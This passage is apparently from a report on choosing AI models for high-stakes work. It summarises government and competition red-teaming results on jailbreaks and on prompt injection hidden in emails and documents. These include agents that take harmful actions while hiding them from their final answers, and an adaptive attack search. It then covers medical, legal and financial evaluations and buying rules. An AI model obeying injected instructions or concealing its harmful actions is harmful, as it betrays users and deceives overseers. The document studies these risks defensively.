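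CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Resistance to jailbreaking matters more for a public chatbot than for a tool that only trusted employees can use.

The evaluation's political context is a reason to read it with care. The US government had directed CAISI to assess "adversary AI", and in the announcement the commerce secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But Chinese models don't automatically do badly in CAISI's tests, as a later evaluation showed.

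CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested an open model from another Chinese company in July. CAISI put agents in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model, used a separate set of cases to choose the most effective attack for each situation, and measured how often that attack worked. None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

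CAISI then used software that repeatedly searched for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of attack than the other open models, but fewer than the closed US models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so it is weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

The difference between the open models would not have shown up in their ability scores. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 91.4% and 90.4% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 75.3% and 73.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Both gaps are within the margin of error. A company choosing between them for an agent that reads email from outside the company still had good reason to prefer GLM-5.2.

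The comparison with US models is less direct. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added safeguards, and it warns that a hosted version of GLM-5.2 could give different results, especially on security. For the US models, CAISI turned on the filters that their developers provide to the public in the security tests but turned them off in the capability tests, so the two sets of scores describe different configurations.

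### A competition with human attackers

Dziemian and colleagues, led by staff of the security company Gray Swan, report on a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models working as coding agents, computer users or assistants with access to other software. An attack counted as successful if the agent took a harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final answer. In a few scenarios, the organisers checked only one of these two conditions.

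Attackers succeeded against all 13 models. The researchers later ran 2,679 successful attacks against those models and two others, skipping attacks that needed images when a model couldn't read images.

| Model | Success rate in the competition | Success rate of the saved attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not in the competition | 16% |

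A model's general ability did not reliably predict these results. The correlation between GPQA Diamond score and the attackers' success rate was -0.31, which is weak and not statistically significant with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Within the Claude family, stronger models resisted better, with attack success rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. The researchers think that how a developer trains its models matters more than the models' general ability.

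Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, and their companies' models were among those tested. The organisers hid the models' names from the attackers, which makes favouritism less likely. Most models ran without extended reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5 ran with it, so the conditions weren't quite equal.

The published rates leave out many attacks that did harm but left a visible trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly double its published rate. A company whose agent can make payments should look at the higher figure, because the money is gone even if the agent reports the transfer.

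However, the attackers had unusual advantages. They could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The researchers therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks under these conditions, not as estimates of how often real attacks succeed.

### Whether a security leaderboard would fill the gap

A public ranking of models by resistance to attack would add information that quality scores leave out. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says such comparisons can help users understand the risks of the models they might adopt. But a security score goes out of date in a way that a mathematics score does not, because attackers change their methods to get around defences.

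GLM-5.2, for example, resisted every public attack it was tested against. A leaderboard that used only those attacks would have ranked it level with any other model that resisted them all, and would not have shown the difference that CAISI's tailored attacks exposed. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences against which attacks had a reported success rate of 0%.

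A low attack success rate also gives less protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 malicious emails has a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. At a rate of 8.5%, ten emails give a 59% chance. The attempts aren't really independent, but in the competition successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace even against the strongest models.

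Defences also change between model versions. The saved attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 16% of the time. A buyer who ruled out the whole family because of the older result would have missed a large improvement. The ranking also depended on the choice of attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in the competition, but Qwen3 VL 235B did worst against the saved attacks, which worked on it 53% of the time.

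Attack success rates also vary with the kind of work a model does. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a computer through screenshots and in 8.9% when it called other software directly. A single score averages over such differences, just as a single "safety" score hides the weak agreement among safety benchmarks.

Model rankings also do not account for an agent's permissions, which can matter more than the model. Suppose two agents each receive 1,000 malicious emails a year. The first can pay invoices of up to $5,000, and attackers mislead its model 0.5% of the time. Five successful attacks could cost $25,000. The second can only draft replies for an employee to check, and attackers mislead its model 8.5% of the time. If each bad draft wastes $20 of the employee's time, 85 of them cost $1,700, so the second agent is safer to run despite its much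 weaker model.

Public security results are most useful for ruling models out. If well-known attacks often succeed against a model, a company shouldn't use it for an agent that reads outside material and can act on it, unless strict limits on its actions would contain the damage. Bad results also matter because an attacker who prepares for a well-defended model can expect to get into poorly defended ones as well. In the competition, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely succeeded against the strongest.

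The same results matter much less for a model that summarises a company's own reports and has no access to other software. An outsider would first have to get text into those reports, and even then the worst outcome would be a bad summary.

A company can test its finished system by adding a harmless instruction to a few dozen test documents, such as a request that the agent end its summary with a particular word, and counting how often the word appears. If it appears at all, the agent has followed instructions from a document it was only supposed to read. Passing this test shows only that the agent resisted a very simple trick, so a company whose agent can move money or delete records should also hire testers who will keep changing their approach until something works.

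## Choosing a model when errors do serious harm

A model can also send money to the wrong person or delete the wrong record when no one is attacking it. When a single mistake can injure someone or cost thousands of dollars, a buyer needs to know how serious a model's errors are as well as how many it makes.

### Why the more accurate model can be the worse choice

Suppose an insurer tests two models on the same 10,000 claims. A minor error, such as filing a claim under the wrong heading, costs $5 of a clerk's time. A severe one, such as paying a claim that the policy excludes, costs $5,000.

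| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 90% |
| Minor errors | 720 | 980 |
| Severe errors | 80 | 20 |
| Cost of minor errors | $3,600 | $4,900 |
| Cost of severe errors | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost of errors | $403,600 | $104,900 |

Model A is more accurate, but its errors cost almost four times as much as model B's, a difference of about $30 per claim. Model B would therefore still be the better choice if it cost $20 more per claim to run.

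The insurer can reach this conclusion without knowing the exact costs. Model A makes 60 more severe errors and 260 fewer minor ones, so it is the better choice only if a severe error costs less than 260/60, or about 4.3, times as much as a minor one. If a minor error costs $5, a severe one would have to cost less than about $22.

Most benchmarks count every wrong answer equally, because the designers can't know how serious an error will be for each user. The same wrong dose of a medicine might lose a student one mark in a practice quiz and kill a patient on a hospital ward.

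Some errors also can't sensibly be traded for savings. A hospital wouldn't accept one more missed heart attack in return for a thousand hours of saved typing. It should set a limit on the rate of such errors, drop every model that exceeds it, and compare costs only among the remaining models.

A limit on one kind of error needs to be set together with a limit on the opposite kind. A triage system, which decides how urgently patients need care, can avoid missing any emergency by sending every caller to hospital. *ALLMTS* (2026) found that language models sent up to 44% of callers to more urgent care than they needed. When the developers had a model work through the written guidelines that telephone nurses use, accuracy rose from 47% to 95%. On a subset of 50 scenarios, the rate of excessive urgency fell to 2% or less. The comparison comes from the system's developers, but it suggests that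 a buyer can sometimes reduce a dangerous kind of error by changing the software around the model.

### How many clean cases it takes to trust a model

Severe errors are usually rare, so a small test may not contain any. If the insurer had tested both models on 200 claims, it should have expected 1.6 severe errors from model A and 0.4 from model B. Assuming the errors are independent, model A would have made no severe errors in 20% of such tests, and no more of them than model B in about a third.

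A test with no severe errors still gives an upper limit on their true rate. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately:

95% upper limit on the error rate = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases with no severe error | Upper limit on the rate | Severe errors this allows in 10,000 cases |
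|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

To show that a model makes severe errors in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, a buyer needs to test it on about 3,000 cases and find no severe errors. If the model makes one, the buyer needs about 4,700 cases. Running 300 cases ten times each doesn't help much, because the cases have to be different.

A buyer can often learn more by testing a model on cases where a severe error is possible than by testing it on a random sample. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 patient messages a year, 200 of them urgent, and wants a model to sort them. A random sample of 3,000 messages would contain only about 60 urgent ones. Even if the model recognised all 60, it could miss up to 5% of urgent messages in use.

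If the clinic instead collects 300 urgent messages from its records and the model recognises them all, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1%, or about two missed messages a year. The clinic also needs a sample of ordinary messages to count false alarms. But the records may not correctly label urgent messages that staff missed, and those are probably the hardest to recognise.

### When members of the public use the model

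A medical exam score shows whether a model can find the answer when an examiner has already picked out the relevant facts. Patients have to work out which facts to mention, then understand and follow the advice.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs as medical assistants with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a medical scenario, listed conditions that might explain it, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search.

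When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group was significantly better than the people using the models at naming relevant conditions, and about as good at choosing the right action.

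| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right action alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

A health service choosing among the three models by how well they named conditions would have picked Llama 3, which was nearly perfect at this but was the most likely to give the wrong advice about where to go for care.

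In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Users also often didn't include the relevant condition in their answer, even when the model had mentioned it. Only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and users weren't much better at picking out the right ones.

Small differences in users' wording could also lead to dangerous advice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One got advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

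Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual cheap tests, did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored under 20%. Language models playing patients got better results than the real participants, and the two sets of results were only weakly related.

All three models are now old, so the percentages don't describe current products. A larger and more recent study suggests that better design can close some of the gap. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to five versions of a medical assistant. One version let users decide what to say, as most chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average 28% more accurate.

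Doctors who read the same conversations were less likely than the assistant to include the right diagnosis in a list of five. But the doctors couldn't ask their own questions, and the study counted a diagnosis as right if it matched what the user later reported hearing from a healthcare provider. Only 1,228 users reported one. The study also didn't measure what users decided to do after reading the assistant's list, a step at which many of the Oxford participants had failed.

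Users with medical training may get more out of a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 medical students in which 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with a model's help and 32.4% without it. So a hospital buying a tool for its doctors shouldn't assume they will do as badly as the public, and a company building a public chatbot shouldn't rely on results from doctors.

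### How the form of the question changes the result

In early 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, on scenarios written by doctors. In more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department, it told patients to seek care within 24 to 48 hours instead, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). In borderline cases, its advice also changed, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends in the scenario had played down the symptoms.

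Isaac Kohane, who chairs Harvard's department of biomedical informatics and wasn't involved in the study, said that language models were "least safe at the clinical extremes" (TechTarget, *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*). OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect normal use, because the service is designed for follow-up questions (Advisory Board, 2026).

OpenAI's objection has some support. The researchers had made the model answer with one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) tested five models on the same asthma emergency 25 times in each of two formats.

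| Model | Recommended emergency care, choosing a letter | Recommended emergency care, in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

A buyer who saw only the first column would have rejected three models that gave the right advice in ordinary sentences. The ranking also depended on the exact prompt. With the Mount Sinai team's original wording, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for all 16 versions of an asthma case, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so for only seven.

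This doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test the product, and they used language models to write their main set of 17 scenarios and to judge the free-text answers. Across that set, accuracy was only 70% with natural messages and 64% in the exam format. A buyer should test a model with the kind of messages its users send and in the format its software will use. If that software needs a single letter to route a call, the poor results in the first column are the relevant ones.

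Newer models have the same problem to some degree. In November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, with judges who didn't know which model had answered. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable and most consistent answers. But all three made major safety errors, especially in urgent cases, and the researchers advise against letting any of them act alone in deciding on emergency care.

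### What trials in clinics have found

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE system with 100 real patients at a clinic in Boston. AMIE interviewed each patient by text up to five days before an appointment. A doctor watched each conversation and could stop it, but none had to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Assessors who didn't know who had written each treatment plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe as the clinic's, but less practical and less cost-effective.

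No doctor had to stop any of the 100 conversations, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, a service with 10,000 conversations a year would need a doctor to step in 300 times. The patients were also easier than average, because the clinic had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy, mental health complaints and anyone whose main language wasn't English. These precautions were sensible for a first trial, but they left out many of the people a public service has to help.

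*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors, to work with or without a model that commented on their notes. The model cost about four cents per patient.

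Officers with the model wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimated that the model reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. A buyer who judged the model only by the notes would have expected a clearer benefit to patients.

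The reviewers found no serious harm caused by the model, but the researchers say a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths. A hospital can't run a trial that large before buying a model, so it has to keep watching for rare harms after it starts using one.

An earlier review of an older version of the same tool shows that a model with a good score can still make severe errors. In Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, doctors checked 1,469 records and found that the model's advice followed local guidelines 99% of the time. They also judged 115 of the responses (7.8%) to contain harmful advice, 37 of them with a major safety concern. A response could follow the guidelines overall and still recommend an unsuitable drug.

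Even with a clinician in charge, the harmful advice appeared at least partly in the final notes in 67 of the 115 cases, although follow-up found that no patient had come to harm. The tool also reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 cases, so it probably prevented some errors. If an insurer's staff let through the same share of model A's 80 severe errors, about 47 would still reach customers, more than twice as many as model B makes without review.

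### Microsoft's simulated cases

The best recent results for AI in medicine come from a simulation. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" suggest diagnoses, debate them and decide which tests to order. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians with reference materials got 36% right. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

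The hard set contained 304 cases, according to Park (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24, so a gap of 47 points is far too large to be due to luck in the choice of cases. The gap is strong evidence that the system can reason from medical facts to an unusual diagnosis, and a hospital that wants second opinions on hard-to-diagnose patients has good reason to consider the system.

The comparison is less relevant to other uses. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the physicians were generalists. Park adds an objection from TechCrunch that hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or teams. Most patients also don't have the kind of illness that medical journals write up. A system that suggests a rare disease for every headache might do well on the hard cases but order many unnecessary scans in an ordinary clinic.

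A simulated patient can't leave out an embarrassing symptom, misunderstand the advice or fail to turn up for a test. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study didn't establish whether the system would improve patients' outcomes. Microsoft has arranged to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where AMIE's trial also took place. Until those results arrive, a hospital can use the 83% score to justify running its own trial, but not to justify deploying the system without one.

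### Similar scores in law and finance

Two models can get nearly the same score on contract review but make different errors. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models confidentiality agreements and asked whether each agreement supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. For 30 of the contracts, they asked each model one question 12 times, varying the other questions and the order in which they asked them.

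When asked 30 questions 12 times each, a specialised model called Jev got 286 of 360 answers right, and Qwen-3.5-9B got 285. But Jev answered 23 questions correctly every time, while Qwen did so on only 18. Jev also gave the same wrong answer all 12 times on five questions, compared with two for Qwen. A law firm could catch some of Qwen's errors by asking each question twice and checking any disagreement, but that wouldn't reveal the errors Jev made every time.

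The models also made different kinds of error. The researchers tested four of the models on another 93 contracts, again with 12 answers each.

| | Jev | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 85% |
| Accuracy when the contract contradicts the statement | 92% | 66% |
| Accuracy when the contract doesn't mention it | 60% | 85% |

Suppose a client thinks it is allowed to share a document with its suppliers, but the contract forbids this. Sonnet is more likely than Jev to miss the conflict, which could lead to a lawsuit. Jev is more likely to report a restriction that isn't in the contract, but a lawyer can usually catch that error by reading the clause.

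The published percentages work out to 12 misjudged answers about contradictions for Jev and 53 for Sonnet, but Jev made 146 more errors of other kinds. If missing a contradiction does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as any other error, Jev's errors do less harm in total, even though its accuracy is nine points lower. However, only 13 of the 93 contracts contradicted the statement, so the firm should test both models on many more contradictions before it relies on this difference.

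GPT-6 Astra, a strong general model, had no advantage over Gemini 3.5 Flash on this task. On the full set of 123 contracts, GPT-6 Astra scored 81.8% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 82.5%, a difference well within the noise. GPT-6 Astra also cost about 68 times as much per contract.

The evidence from finance is more limited. For a master's dissertation, *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) built 12 tasks that a financial adviser's assistant might do, such as calculating a client's net worth and sending a summary, and tested an agent on them. The agent had less trouble with the arithmetic than with finding the right files, saving results in the right place and delivering them. More specific instructions generally helped.

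The study tested mainly one agent on invented data, so its success rates are weak evidence about current models. It still gives a buyer a reason to look beyond scores on financial exams. Sending a correct valuation to the wrong client breaches confidentiality, but the valuation would count as a success on a question-and-answer benchmark.

### What official rules ask of buyers

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including choosing job applicants, scoring people's credit, pricing life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. Many medical devices that use AI also count. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. The organisation must also stop using the system if it has reason to think the system is dangerous.

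A company that builds its own hiring tool on a general-purpose model can also take on the supplier's heavier duties. These include testing the tool against measures and thresholds that the company has set in advance to suit the tool's purpose. A public leaderboard ranking wouldn't meet that requirement.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A buyer should check the dates now in force for its kind of system before signing a contract.

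In April 2025, two memoranda from the White House budget office set rules for US federal agencies, one on buying AI and the other on using it. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. They have to test the system before using it, in a way that reflects what they expect in practice, then assess its impact, train its operators and keep monitoring it. An agency that can't inspect a supplier's model can test it by sending it queries and studying the answers. The memoranda don't bind private companies, but a hospital or bank could use the same safeguards.

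NIST published draft guidance on benchmark tests of language models in January 2026. It recommends that testers decide what they want to find out before they choose a benchmark, and report how they ran it and how uncertain the results are. The guidance is voluntary and covers automated benchmarks, so it can help a buyer judge a supplier's score but doesn't replace a trial with real users.

### A procedure for choosing

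The clinic that wants a model to sort its patients' messages could proceed like this:

1. Set the conditions. The clinic decides where its data may go, how long a reply may take and how much it can spend. It defines a severe error (marking an urgent message as routine) and sets limits, such as missing no more than 1% of urgent messages and raising false alarms on no more than 20% of routine ones. It does this before anyone sees a result.
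2. Make a shortlist from public scores. It drops models that do badly on the tests closest to its work, and keeps any that are statistically tied with the leaders. Three or four candidates are enough.
3. Give every candidate the same cases. It uses 300 urgent and 300 routine messages from its own records, sent through the service and software it plans to use. Doctors judge the answers without knowing which model gave them.
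4. Count severe errors separately. It rejects any model that exceeds a limit, then compares the rest on total cost, including the cost of their errors. If none is left, it can give the model a safer job, such as drafting replies for a nurse to check.
5. Run a supervised trial. At first, nurses sort the messages as usual and don't see the model's answers, so the clinic can compare the two. Later, nurses see the model's answers and approve or change them.
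6. Keep monitoring. A doctor checks a random sample of messages every week, and the clinic repeats the full test whenever the model, the prompt or the host changes.

In the fifth step, the clinic should also test whether its nurses catch the model's errors. It can include a few deliberately wrong answers in a practice set and count how many the nurses miss. Judging by the Kenyan records, the number could be high.

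Weekly checks will reveal only large changes. If a doctor checks 50 randomly chosen messages a week and the rate of severe errors is 0.2%, the doctor will find one about every ten weeks. If an update raises the rate to 0.8%, the doctor will find one about every two and a half weeks. The clinic might need a couple of months to be sure the rate had changed, so it should also investigate every complaint and every patient who ends up in hospital soon after a "routine" message.

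Small samples are the procedure's main weakness. If one model misses a single urgent message out of 300 and another misses four, a paired comparison can't rule out chance. The clinic can reasonably prefer the first model, but it shouldn't pay much more for it on that evidence.

Experts' time is the largest expense. If two doctors each spend two minutes on every answer, judging 600 answers from each of three models takes 120 hours. At $100 an hour, that costs $12,000, while the model might cost only $400 a year at the four cents per patient reported in Kenya. The clinic can save much of this money by having doctors look only at answers that differ from its records or from another model's answer, although it will then miss errors that all of them share. Several clinics could also split the cost of one set of cases if their patients are similar.

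A team can also overfit to its own test by adjusting the prompt until the model does well on those particular cases. A model that makes severe errors in 1% of cases has a 13% chance of getting through 200 cases without one. If the team tries ten equally good prompts and their errors are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one prompt will produce no severe errors. The real chance would be lower, because different prompts tend to fail on the same cases, but a perfect record from the best of ten prompts is still much weaker evidence than the rule of three suggests.

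The remedy is to set some cases aside until the team has chosen the model and the prompt, then test that combination on them. But holding back half of the 300 urgent messages leaves only 150 for the final test, and if the model misses none of those, the result shows only that it misses fewer than 2% of urgent messages. If the team then changes the prompt in response to the results, it needs new cases for the next final test.
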